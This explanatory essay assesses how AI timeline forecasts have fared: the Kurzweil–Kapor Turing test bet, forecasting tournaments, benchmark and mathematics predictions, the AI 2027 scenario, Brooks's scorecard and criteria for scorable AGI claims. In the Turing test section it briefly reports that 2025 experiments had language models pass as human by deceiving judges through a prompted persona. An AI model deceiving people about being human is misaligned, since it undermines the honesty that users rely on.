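Forecasters think Kurzweil has a good chance of winning, but they disagree about how good. In October 2025, forecasters answering Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the chance at 85%. On Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money, his chance of winning was 60% in July 2025. In November, Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* listed two similar questions at 52% and 55%.

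The 85% is also higher than another Metaculus forecast implies. For a long Turing test with well-informed judges who try to expose the machine, the median date was May 2029, with a 75% chance that an AI would pass before October 2033, so the chance by the end of 2029 was less than 75%. The forecasters may have thought the test in the bet was easier, or different people may have answered the two questions.

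Kurzweil could lose the bet even if AI becomes capable of passing the test. A commenter on Manifold's *AGI When?* argued that companies train their models to be honest, so nobody will build one that lies well enough to pass. The test does require deception, but in the 2025 experiments researchers got existing models to pass as human just by giving them instructions and a persona, so honesty training may not be much of an obstacle. The commenter also thought either man might concede without a test, for example if Kapor decided AI was obviously intelligent enough.

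Winning the bet would show less than Kurzweil expected in 2002. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) notes that researchers largely stopped using the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago. Kurzweil also expected scientists to build a machine that could pass the test by reverse-engineering the human brain, but today's language models learned mainly from enormous amounts of text. Luu points out that a strict grader could mark a prediction wrong for giving the wrong mechanism, even if the event happens on time.

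Kurzweil has already defended his prediction in case it comes true late. In a film he made about the Singularity, an AI called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would then win the bet, but says his own vision would still be "essentially correct", because Kapor had implied that the event was centuries away, if it ever happened. Kapor bet only that no computer would pass by 2029, so he would be right about the claim the bet was meant to settle, although four years would be a small error for a prediction made thirty years in advance.

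## How have forecasts that came due in 2025 and 2026 scored?

Forecasts of AI progress that came due in 2025 and 2026 more often underestimated progress than overestimated it, unlike the famous early predictions by Simon, Good and Minsky, which overestimated it. Part of the reason is that the early predictions were mostly about human-level AI, while the recent ones are mostly about narrower events that a grader can check within a few years, such as a test score, a company's revenue or a medal in a mathematics competition. Forecasts about robots, driverless cars and chip factories still tend to be too early.

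The best of the newer forecasts are also much easier to score than the entries in Armstrong's database. Organisers asked large groups the same questions in advance and set rules for resolving them, so the record includes successes as well as failures. Some also asked for probabilities, which graders can use to calculate Brier scores.

### Test scores

From June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 superforecasters and specialists. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other subjects. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the superforecasters and specialists hardly changed each other's minds, despite four months of argument and incentives to share their best arguments.

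By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
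| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI systems reached the olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, so their Brier scores on the question are 0.914² = 0.84 and 0.977² = 0.95, both close to the worst possible score of 1. The experts' probability was almost four times as high, but their score is only slightly better.

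Four surprises in the same direction are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same improvements in language models helped produce all of them. If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about one in 32,000, based on the superforecasters' probabilities. If they all depended on a single cause, so that olympiad gold never came without the other three, the chance would have been 2.3%, or about one in 43. For the experts, the corresponding chances are one in 500 and one in 12. The true figures must lie at unknown points between these extremes.

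The superforecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were even more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, far below the superforecasters' forecast of 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate. This may help explain why the two groups scored nearly the same overall.

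Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts, but no more accurate than the rule.

Forecasts made only a year ahead did better. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI's progress during 2025, and 421 responded, mostly readers of its newsletter and followers on X. Half of them expected human-level AI by 2030. Epoch AI worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to analyse the answers. The table gives the median forecasts for five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) notes that OpenAI announced its o3 model part-way through the survey, and three of the starting scores rose.

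| Benchmark | Starting score | After o3 | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | No change | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | No change | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

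The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, but it was easier for people who answered after o3, because they had to foresee a rise of 16 points, while earlier respondents had to foresee 38. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was seven points too high, which is a large error relative to the change people were trying to forecast. The median implied a gain of 16 points over o3's score, and the actual gain was nine.

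Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known score for the year was 66.3%. A later correction raised that score to 72.6%, which increased the error from six points to almost 13. The RE-Bench result may change too. It comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher.

Cybench was the clearest miss. After reading the explanations a few dozen respondents gave for their forecasts, Epoch AI guesses that some ignored the existing trend, while others expected companies to keep quiet about models that were good at hacking.

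By autumn 2026 the errors were larger. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, by the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), compares 18 months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters, the public, AI researchers, company leaders and Todd himself. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI researchers did better but still expected it to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

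Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic about AI than most of its members. He forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's respondents, who answered several months before Todd, had forecast a higher score for the end of 2025 than he did for the end of 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

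Todd did better on METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Most forecasters expected three hours by the end of 2026, but models reached that in April. Todd had forecast six hours, which still seemed on track in October.

Todd gives two reasons for his low forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would stay fast or slow down again, so he often chose a figure about halfway between. He had also treated every percentage point on a benchmark as an equal step, whereas he now thinks that going from 2% to 4% is as big an advance as going from 10% to 20%. On that view, if a score has just risen from 2% to 4%, a forecast of another two points will be far too low.

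Open Philanthropy published an analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament with prize money, in which 69 of 111 questions about AI had resolved by June 2023. Here too, forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks. They had overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and slightly overestimated economic measures.

### Problems in mathematics

Mathematics produced the largest errors. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a survey that AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 of researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asked when AI would solve an open problem comparable to a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd gives the median answer as about 2054. OpenAI's AI solved one of the seven, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years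 before the median forecast.

A median date doesn't show how unlikely the researchers thought such an early Navier–Stokes solution was. If they assumed a constant chance of a solution each year and a median wait of thirty years, they would have given about a 4% chance of one within 21 months. An event with a 4% chance can happen without the forecast being poor, but Todd writes that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

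Other groups gave earlier dates, but they were also surprised. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert on their panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The panel's experts gave only 10% for 2027. Todd gave 7% by December 2027, which he calls "woefully off".

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median date of December 2035 in June 2026, shortly before the solution came, though only 17 people had answered. They put the chance of a solution before 2030 at about a quarter. The rules require that the AI worked independently and that the solution is published in a peer-reviewed journal, so the official resolution date could be well after September 2026, which would make the forecasts look slightly better than they were.

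In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Yet in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. This is possible because forecasters choose which predictions to list, and one that few people dispute counts as much as a bold one. Marcus's first prediction for 2026, for example, was that AGI would not arrive in that year or the next, and he doubted that many people would publicly disagree.

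In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have named AI solving Millennium problems as a sign that it was time to panic. He complains that people now dismiss each achievement and ask about the next one. His colleagues had named an event without a date, so nobody can score them on timing, but they had at least said in advance what would change their minds.

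#### Was the Riemann hypothesis a good example?

Armstrong and Sotala argued in 2012 that nobody can predict when an insight will come. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Researchers used AI to prove it in November 2026. This supports the argument in one respect, since less than two years earlier even AI specialists had thought a result of that importance was decades away.

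But Armstrong and Sotala used the example to distinguish insight from "grind" (hard work and money), and AI has made the two harder to tell apart. Todd's forecast was so low partly because he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas.

Mathematicians' reactions suggest that OpenAI's new proofs contain real ideas. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to more than a hundred problems, and the mathematics blog Proofs and Prompts collected responses in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Roman Sauer found that the AI had used one of his own tricks, replacing a geometric object with one from another branch of mathematics, to solve two problems that he thought could hardly be more different. He called the solutions "deeply creative". Tim Santens had considered another result "complete science fiction".

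If companies can get ideas like these by running more AI for longer, a forecast based on computing trends becomes more reasonable, even for problems that need insight. It might give a fair estimate of how many problems on a long list AI will solve in a year, though it still wouldn't give a date for any particular proof. Nobody seems to have asked the 1,580 researchers how many problems they expect AI to solve from such a list.

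### Revenue, risk and the wider economy

Even people who expected rapid progress underestimated how much money AI would make. The median respondent in AI Digest's survey predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure was partly out of date, at $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, and Epoch AI checked whether this explained the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even with the correct starting figure, the most optimistic of them would have predicted only about $19 billion.

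Superforecasters also underestimated revenue the next year. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast may be too high, with a median of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year.

Forecasts of AI's effects on the wider public were generally either more accurate or too high. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by late 2026, and he thinks they were right. AI Digest's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Most forecasters in Todd's comparison, however, underestimated one measure of everyday use. They expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%.

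AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were.

| Type of risk | Median chance of a higher rating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | 40% | No ruling |

The average Brier score on the three resolved questions is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to measure calibration. Nobody could resolve the fourth question because OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, which shows a problem with using a company's decisions as the test.

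Company leaders have the shortest timelines, and Todd judges them fairly kindly. He says that anyone who took what leaders expected in six months and allowed six to 18 months for it would have done well. The results are less favorable in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that had graded five of its 12 forecasts by August 2026. It marks one as right, the olympiad gold medal. The ones it marks as wrong include Dario Amodei's claim that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

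The website logs what it considers the loudest predictions, so its one-in-five hit rate is no more representative of forecasts in general than the all-failure record of Boys Who Cried AI. The website's list also mixes small timing errors with larger misses. Todd's allowance of up to a year would excuse a prediction about coding that came true a few months late, but not Musk's, since no AI was smarter than every human by late 2026.

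### Grading a scenario

Some forecasters write a story instead of a list of predictions. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, which describes how AI might develop from 2025 to the end of 2027. In the story, AI takes over all coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. The lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

A grader can't judge a scenario only by whether all of it came true, because even a very good one will probably be wrong somewhere. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

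Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, therefore measured how fast real events were moving compared with the story. They call the result a pace multiplier, where 1 means events are on schedule and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. For example, in the story an AI company reaches a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, so its pace was about a third of the story's.

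In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at roughly 65%. In July they raised it to about 75% after a preliminary look at newer data. The February figure depends on how one combines the predictions, and the choice of method makes a bigger difference than five months of new evidence did. They grouped the predictions into categories first, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo think these are worse measures.

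The individual measures vary even more. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the story. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were forecast to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. Nobody outside the companies has good data on the size of the largest training run, so Lifland and Kokotajlo had to rely on an uncertain estimate.

AI 2027 was published with a graph of how METR's time horizon would grow, and the graph contained an error. Progress has been 0.66 times as fast as the line on that graph, but 1.04 times as fast as a central run of the model behind the scenario. This corrected line is the better test of the model. The public forecast should still be graded against the original graph, because readers never saw the corrected one.

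If the pace stays constant, the multiplier also gives new dates for the rest of the story. The story's transition from automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. The table shows those periods divided by the multiplier.

| Pace | Transition begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 | End of 2028 |
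| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo don't expect the pace to stay constant, because they think computing power and staff numbers will grow more slowly. In February they moved the 65% range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The arithmetic also assumes that the later steps will happen at all. The graded predictions cover only 2025, when AI was doing more of what it already did. The story's most disputed claim is that AI research will speed up sharply once AI does the work, and a good pace in 2025 is little evidence for that.

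A multiplier below 1 doesn't mean the authors were overconfident. Todd points out that the scenario described the course of events they thought most likely, and that their median dates were later. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded the parts of the story that have no numbers. They explain their reasons and have published a spreadsheet of the quantitative rulings, but some verdicts are generous. In the story, AI agents in 2025 work more like employees and take instructions through office chat programs such as Slack. Lifland and Kokotajlo call this fairly accurate because people did give coding agents more independence, though they admit that there probably wasn't much use through Slack. AI Forecast Ledger looked at the same year and mostly the same products, and marks Altman's similar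 claim about agents in the workforce as a miss.

#### The 2021 essay about 2026

Kokotajlo had written a similar story, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He reviewed it with the editor Clara Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Both thought it had turned out surprisingly accurate.

| What the essay described | What happened |
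|---|---|
| Excitement and large revenues from chatbots in 2023 | Happened on time |
| US limits on China's access to chips in 2024 | Happened in 2022 |
| In 2025, models that run longer and work in teams matter more than larger models | Largely happened |
| AI assistants arrive in 2026 | Happened on time, in Kokotajlo's view |
| New factories ease the chip shortage by 2024 | The shortage got worse |
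| AI propaganda spreads, and political groups move to separate technology by 2026 | Mostly didn't happen |

Kokotajlo got some results right for the wrong reasons. He expected companies to create agents by training language models on games, especially Diplomacy, a board game that involves negotiation. Companies instead trained the models on mathematics, coding and web research. This mistake hardly matters to someone who wants to know when useful agents will arrive, but it counts against Kokotajlo in judging how well he understands AI development. He did foresee, however, that developers would combine language models with the training methods used for game-playing programs.

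He also said his claims about chip factories weren't quantitative enough to judge how wrong they were. The successful predictions are also vague, since the essay gives no threshold for when "the age of the AI assistant" has begun. He accepted that he was probably wrong about propaganda, but said its true effect could be anything from negligible to as large as he described, because the people who run fake accounts don't publish their results.

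Kokotajlo has the strongest motive to grade his own essay kindly. Collier questioned him closely on his misses, but had picked the essay after noticing how much it got right. Nobody has reviewed all the other essays from 2021 about the world in 2026, and the best of hundreds would look impressive even if the writers had been guessing. But few people wrote anything so detailed, and several of the essay's successes depend on one another less than the tournament's benchmark scores did. Chip controls, chatbot revenue and AI assistants could each have gone differently, so the essay deserves some credit. Kokotajlo says he was partly lucky with the exact years.

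### A sceptic's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who described Maes's talk, has been grading his own predictions since 2019. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, intending to calm what he saw as irrational excitement. He promised to review them every January until 2050.

Each of Brooks's predictions says that an event will happen by a certain year, no earlier than a certain year, or not in his lifetime, meaning not before 2050 (Brooks, 2020). He marks a prediction green if it was accurate, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic. He keeps the original wording from year to year.

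In January 2026, Brooks judged that his predictions had held up well but were "a little too optimistic" overall (*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*). In his latest review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), published that summer, he ruled early on seven predictions because he thought their outcomes were no longer in doubt.

| Event | Prediction made in 2018 | Brooks's ruling |
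|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Right |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | No earlier than 2027 | Right |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Right |
| A robot gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | Right |
| Robots carry parcels from the van into the house | No earlier than 2028 | Right |
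| Regular orbital flights for paying customers | No earlier than 2027 | Right |
| Tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week | By 2026 | Too optimistic |

All six successes are "no earlier than" predictions, which are easier to get right than predictions of a specific date. Brooks will have been right about taxis in fifty cities whether they arrive in 2029, in 2090 or never. He recognised this in 2020, when he considered using a paler blue for events that still hadn't happened years after such a date. But the predictions were bolder in 2018 than they look now. Some readers took offence at his pessimism about electric cars, which made up less than 8.5% of US sales in 2025. His predictions also proved much more accurate than Musk's April 2019 promise of a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020.

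Brooks's rulings are less convincing where technology moved faster than he expected. He predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service would pick up and drop off passengers anywhere they liked, even within a limited part of a major US city. Waymo appears to offer this already, and most graders would probably mark the prediction as too pessimistic. Brooks still lists it as open because people at Waymo can send instructions to cars that get stuck. He has a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases like this, where something looks like what he said would take longer but isn't what companies had promised.

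He had already written in January 2019 that a truly driverless service could have no human operating the car remotely, so he didn't invent this standard to save the prediction. But he now allows remote helpers for the prediction about fifty cities, which is fair to his critics because it makes that prediction harder for him to get right. An outside grader would have to use one definition of "driverless" for both predictions.

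Brooks also predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that someone had already published papers on it. He counts this as correct because language models became famous in 2023 and the key paper came out in 2017, though he admits he had no idea it would be language models. But language models are a form of deep learning, so a strict grader could say that nothing has yet come after deep learning and that the question is still open.

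Brooks's record differs from Todd's mainly because they covered different subjects. Brooks asked mostly about machines that have to work in streets, homes and space, where they need factories, permits and safe hardware, while Todd scored predictions about mathematics, programming and revenue. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay fits this pattern, since its clearest mistake about speed concerned the building of chip factories. Kokotajlo disputes that optimists generally expect too much in the physical world, and notes that he predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026 and there are already billions. But chatbots need no new hardware in the user's home, so their popularity doesn't rebut the point about robots.

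Nineteen of Brooks's 2018 predictions remain open, and none is due before 2030. He has added five new predictions for the ten years to 2036, and these will be harder to grade. One is that robots' dexterity will remain "pathetic" compared with that of human hands.

### Do accurate forecasters give better dates for AGI?

Scores on short-term questions have not so far shown whose AGI dates to trust. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, by a margin that chance could explain. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy and people's views on long-term risks, including those from AI.

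Forecasters can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about AGI by decades. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median date for AGI was about 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. They differ partly because Erdil puts less weight than Lifland on benchmark scores as evidence of how close AGI is, so even a perfect forecast of FrontierMath scores wouldn't settle their disagreement.

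Scores also depend on the period they cover. Todd's comparison covers 18 months in which AI kept improving at its faster, post-2024 rate. If progress had slowed to the earlier rate, his halfway forecasts would have been too high, even though the reasoning behind them would have been the same. AI researchers' forecasts looked very different in 2023, when Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked what the 2016 survey's respondents had expected for 32 milestones and concluded that, overall, they had got the pace of progress "just right". Three years later, researchers' most conspicuous forecast was that a Millennium-level proof would come in 2054.

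The tournament's next questions come due in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

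## What makes a timeline claim scorable?

A timeline claim is scorable if it was recorded in advance, defines the event, gives a date and a probability, and names who or what will decide the outcome. Most public claims about AGI fail at least one of these conditions. Even the few that meet all five are hard to learn from, because they all concern the same one-time event, the first arrival of AGI.

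### The five conditions

A claim can't be right or wrong unless the event is defined. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived, in the form of OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra. This is a timeline claim with a horizon of zero, and *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) counts it as his third. In March he had accepted the podcaster Lex Fridman's definition of AGI as AI that could start a technology company and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Huang then hedged, saying that the company wouldn't have to stay that valuable and that the chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia was zero. His September post left out the definition, so nobody can check the claim.

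A claim also needs a date. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". Many readers would take this to mean that AGI was close, but the statement gives no date, so it would not be proved wrong however many years passed without AGI.

A scorable claim also needs a probability. Sarma and colleagues mention that in late 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described AGI as "a decade away". If it arrives in 2031, a grader could call him four years off, or right if he meant a decade at most. If it hasn't arrived by 2036, the size of his mistake will depend on whether he was 50% or 90% sure, which we can't tell from the phrase.

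Someone also has to decide the outcome. On Manifold, people bet on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, which would resolve as yes if weak AGI had been reached and this was "agreed upon by industry experts". The rules didn't specify which experts or how many had to agree. One commenter was interested in a bet of this kind but refused these terms, saying that industry experts are biased.

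Using a published statistic avoids having to choose experts, but the statistic can change for reasons other than AGI. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that he would look for AGI in real interest rates, which should rise by about one percentage point for each point of extra economic growth. But they have already risen three to four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes only some of that to AI companies' spending.

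Finally, someone has to record the claim before the outcome. Marvin Minsky recalled that he and John McCarthy had expected an intelligent system to take between four and 400 years, but he reported this long afterwards, so it doesn't meet this requirement.

The research company Forrester made a forecast that was much easier to score. In August 2025 it defined a first stage of AGI, "competent" AGI, and expected it between 2026 and 2030. After Huang's post, two Forrester analysts ruled in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that GPT-6 Astra met the definition. But Forrester was grading its own forecast, and it put Astra only just over the threshold on two of its three criteria. It also said competent AGI had arrived a year earlier than anybody had thought remotely possible, although its own range began in 2026.

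### How much the definition matters

The table shows how GPT-6 Astra, a single model, fares under four definitions of AGI.

| What counts as AGI | Does GPT-6 Astra qualify? |
|---|---|
| Forrester's "competent" AGI | Yes, according to Forrester |
| AI that can build a $1 billion company | Nobody has shown that it can |
| AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | No, according to Halperin |
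| Technology that can generate $100 billion in profits | Very doubtful, since OpenAI didn't expect to break even until 2030 |

The last definition reportedly comes from OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft. It is the easiest to check, but a company could meet it with a very profitable chatbot, or build a human-level machine and still not meet it because competitors had copied the machine.

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, tried to make the "well-educated adult" standard easier to check with a list of ten tasks, including mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. That objection is fair for the screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could write.

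A better definition may still lack a test. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who helped popularise the term AGI, described it in 2025 as an AI able to do the sorts of thinking that people normally can. Kahn asks which sorts, and which people. In March 2026 Legg and his colleagues at Google DeepMind answered both questions by listing ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition, and suggesting that AGI should at least match the median adult in all ten. But existing tests for five of the faculties were weak, so they announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for better ones. Until those tests exist, a forecast that uses this definition can't be resolved, even though the event it predicts is clear.

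#### A gap of 69 years

Forecast dates can differ enormously even when the definitions are nearly the same. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines doing every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Grace and colleagues defined the first as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the second as the point when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply.

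Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because respondents to both questions were told to consider what was feasible, not what employers would use. They were also told to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a jury member.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, which was more than sixty years in all three of their surveys. They point to two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before estimating when all labour would be automated, respondents did the same for four occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, and thought of one that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking first about an occupation that is hard to automate could easily lead respondents to give a later date for all labour. If so, someone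 who prefers 2047 to 2116 needs a reason to trust one questionnaire over the other.

Asking about feasibility also makes the forecasts harder to grade. In the survey, a narrower task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could choose to implement it and succeed within a year. A grader may therefore have to judge whether a lab could build a system that nobody has built.

### The Metaculus questions

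Metaculus has tried harder than most to write rules that someone can apply. Its question on general AI requires a single system to meet four criteria, though all four leave room for dispute. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the criteria in full.

| Requirement | Possible dispute |
|---|---|
| Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose the machine | A judge might expose a model by asking it to break its developer's rules |
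| Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent | A system that could do all office work but not control a robot would fail |
| Answer 90% of the questions in MMLU, a set of exam questions, and at least 75% in every subject | The model may have seen the questions in training |
| Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | The model may have seen these too |

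The worry about training data is serious. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 was shown MMLU questions with an answer option missing and guessed the missing option 57% of the time. People who care mainly about mental work have criticized the robot requirement because it could put the date years later than the event they want to forecast. Others would say that a machine that can't handle objects doesn't match a human. Both views are reasonable, so the forecast is best read as a date for meeting these four requirements, though nobody knows how many forecasters have read the requirements.

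The question can resolve in three ways, whichever comes first. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets all four requirements. Its developers can make a "confident credible statement" that it would meet them. Or a committee of three, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses, can decide by majority vote.

The developers' route is the weakest, because a company could settle the question without letting anyone else see the robot build the car. When OpenAI released Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote "welcome to the AGI era", according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*. His statement isn't enough to settle the question because he didn't say that Astra met the four requirements, but a more specific statement might have been.

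The easier question, on weakly general AI, has a different problem, because one of its requirements is a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal in the Loebner contest. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) had a median forecast of July 2031, but it closed in March 2025 with the ruling "ambiguous". A grader could still rule on the weakly general AI question, since it needs only a test of the same type, but would have to decide what counts as that type.

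Critics also argue that a developer could meet the easier question's requirements without building a general system, by training one language model specifically on college admission tests, language puzzles and the video game. The rules require a unified system, which can, for example, explain its answers and describe what it is doing in the game. Defenders of the question think this excludes a model with only a few special skills. But a language model trained for those tasks might well be able to describe them, so the rule may not exclude much.

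A platform can avoid most of these disputes by asking whether someone will make a particular statement. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI, and resolved the question as no. Anyone could check that from OpenAI's announcements, though the answer reflects how OpenAI chose to describe GPT-5 more than what it could do.

Metaculus' question *When will the first general AI system be devised* was still open in early December 2026, when it had a median forecast of 15 April 2030. The median in February 2025 had been only 11 days earlier, 4 April 2030, but comparing just those two dates would hide that forecasters had moved it to 2033 and back in the meantime. The median for weakly general AI moved from 2 May 2027 in July 2025 to 23 June 2028 in June 2026, a delay of more than 13 months in less than a year. A month later it had moved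 back to September 2027.

### Why a single arrival date scores badly

Suppose a forecaster avoids all these problems by defining AGI carefully, appointing a judge, and recording a median date of 2047. Whether or not AGI arrives by 2030, the forecast won't be clearly wrong, because a median of 2047 only puts half of the probability before that year. The forecaster may have given AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 or a 2% chance, and we would need the full set of probabilities to know.

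The arrival of AGI is also a single event, and one event is far too few to measure calibration. If a forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, a grader needs about 140 independent ones, by the usual statistical standards, to tell whether such events happen 70% of the time or only 60%.

Asking more forecasters doesn't help, because the same event tests all of them. If a thousand people each give a 70% chance of AGI by 2040, then in 2040 they will all be on the right side of 50% or all on the wrong side. And if fifty people each pick a different year from 2027 to 2076, one of them will be exactly right if AGI arrives in that period, even if they picked at random.

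The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues (2026) finds that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed for calibration. It says that superforecasters know more about forecasting and AI researchers know more about AI, but that there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group. The report rates specific timeline predictions as a signal of low robustness. It gives a high rating to trends in computing power and investment, and to the general shift towards earlier dates.

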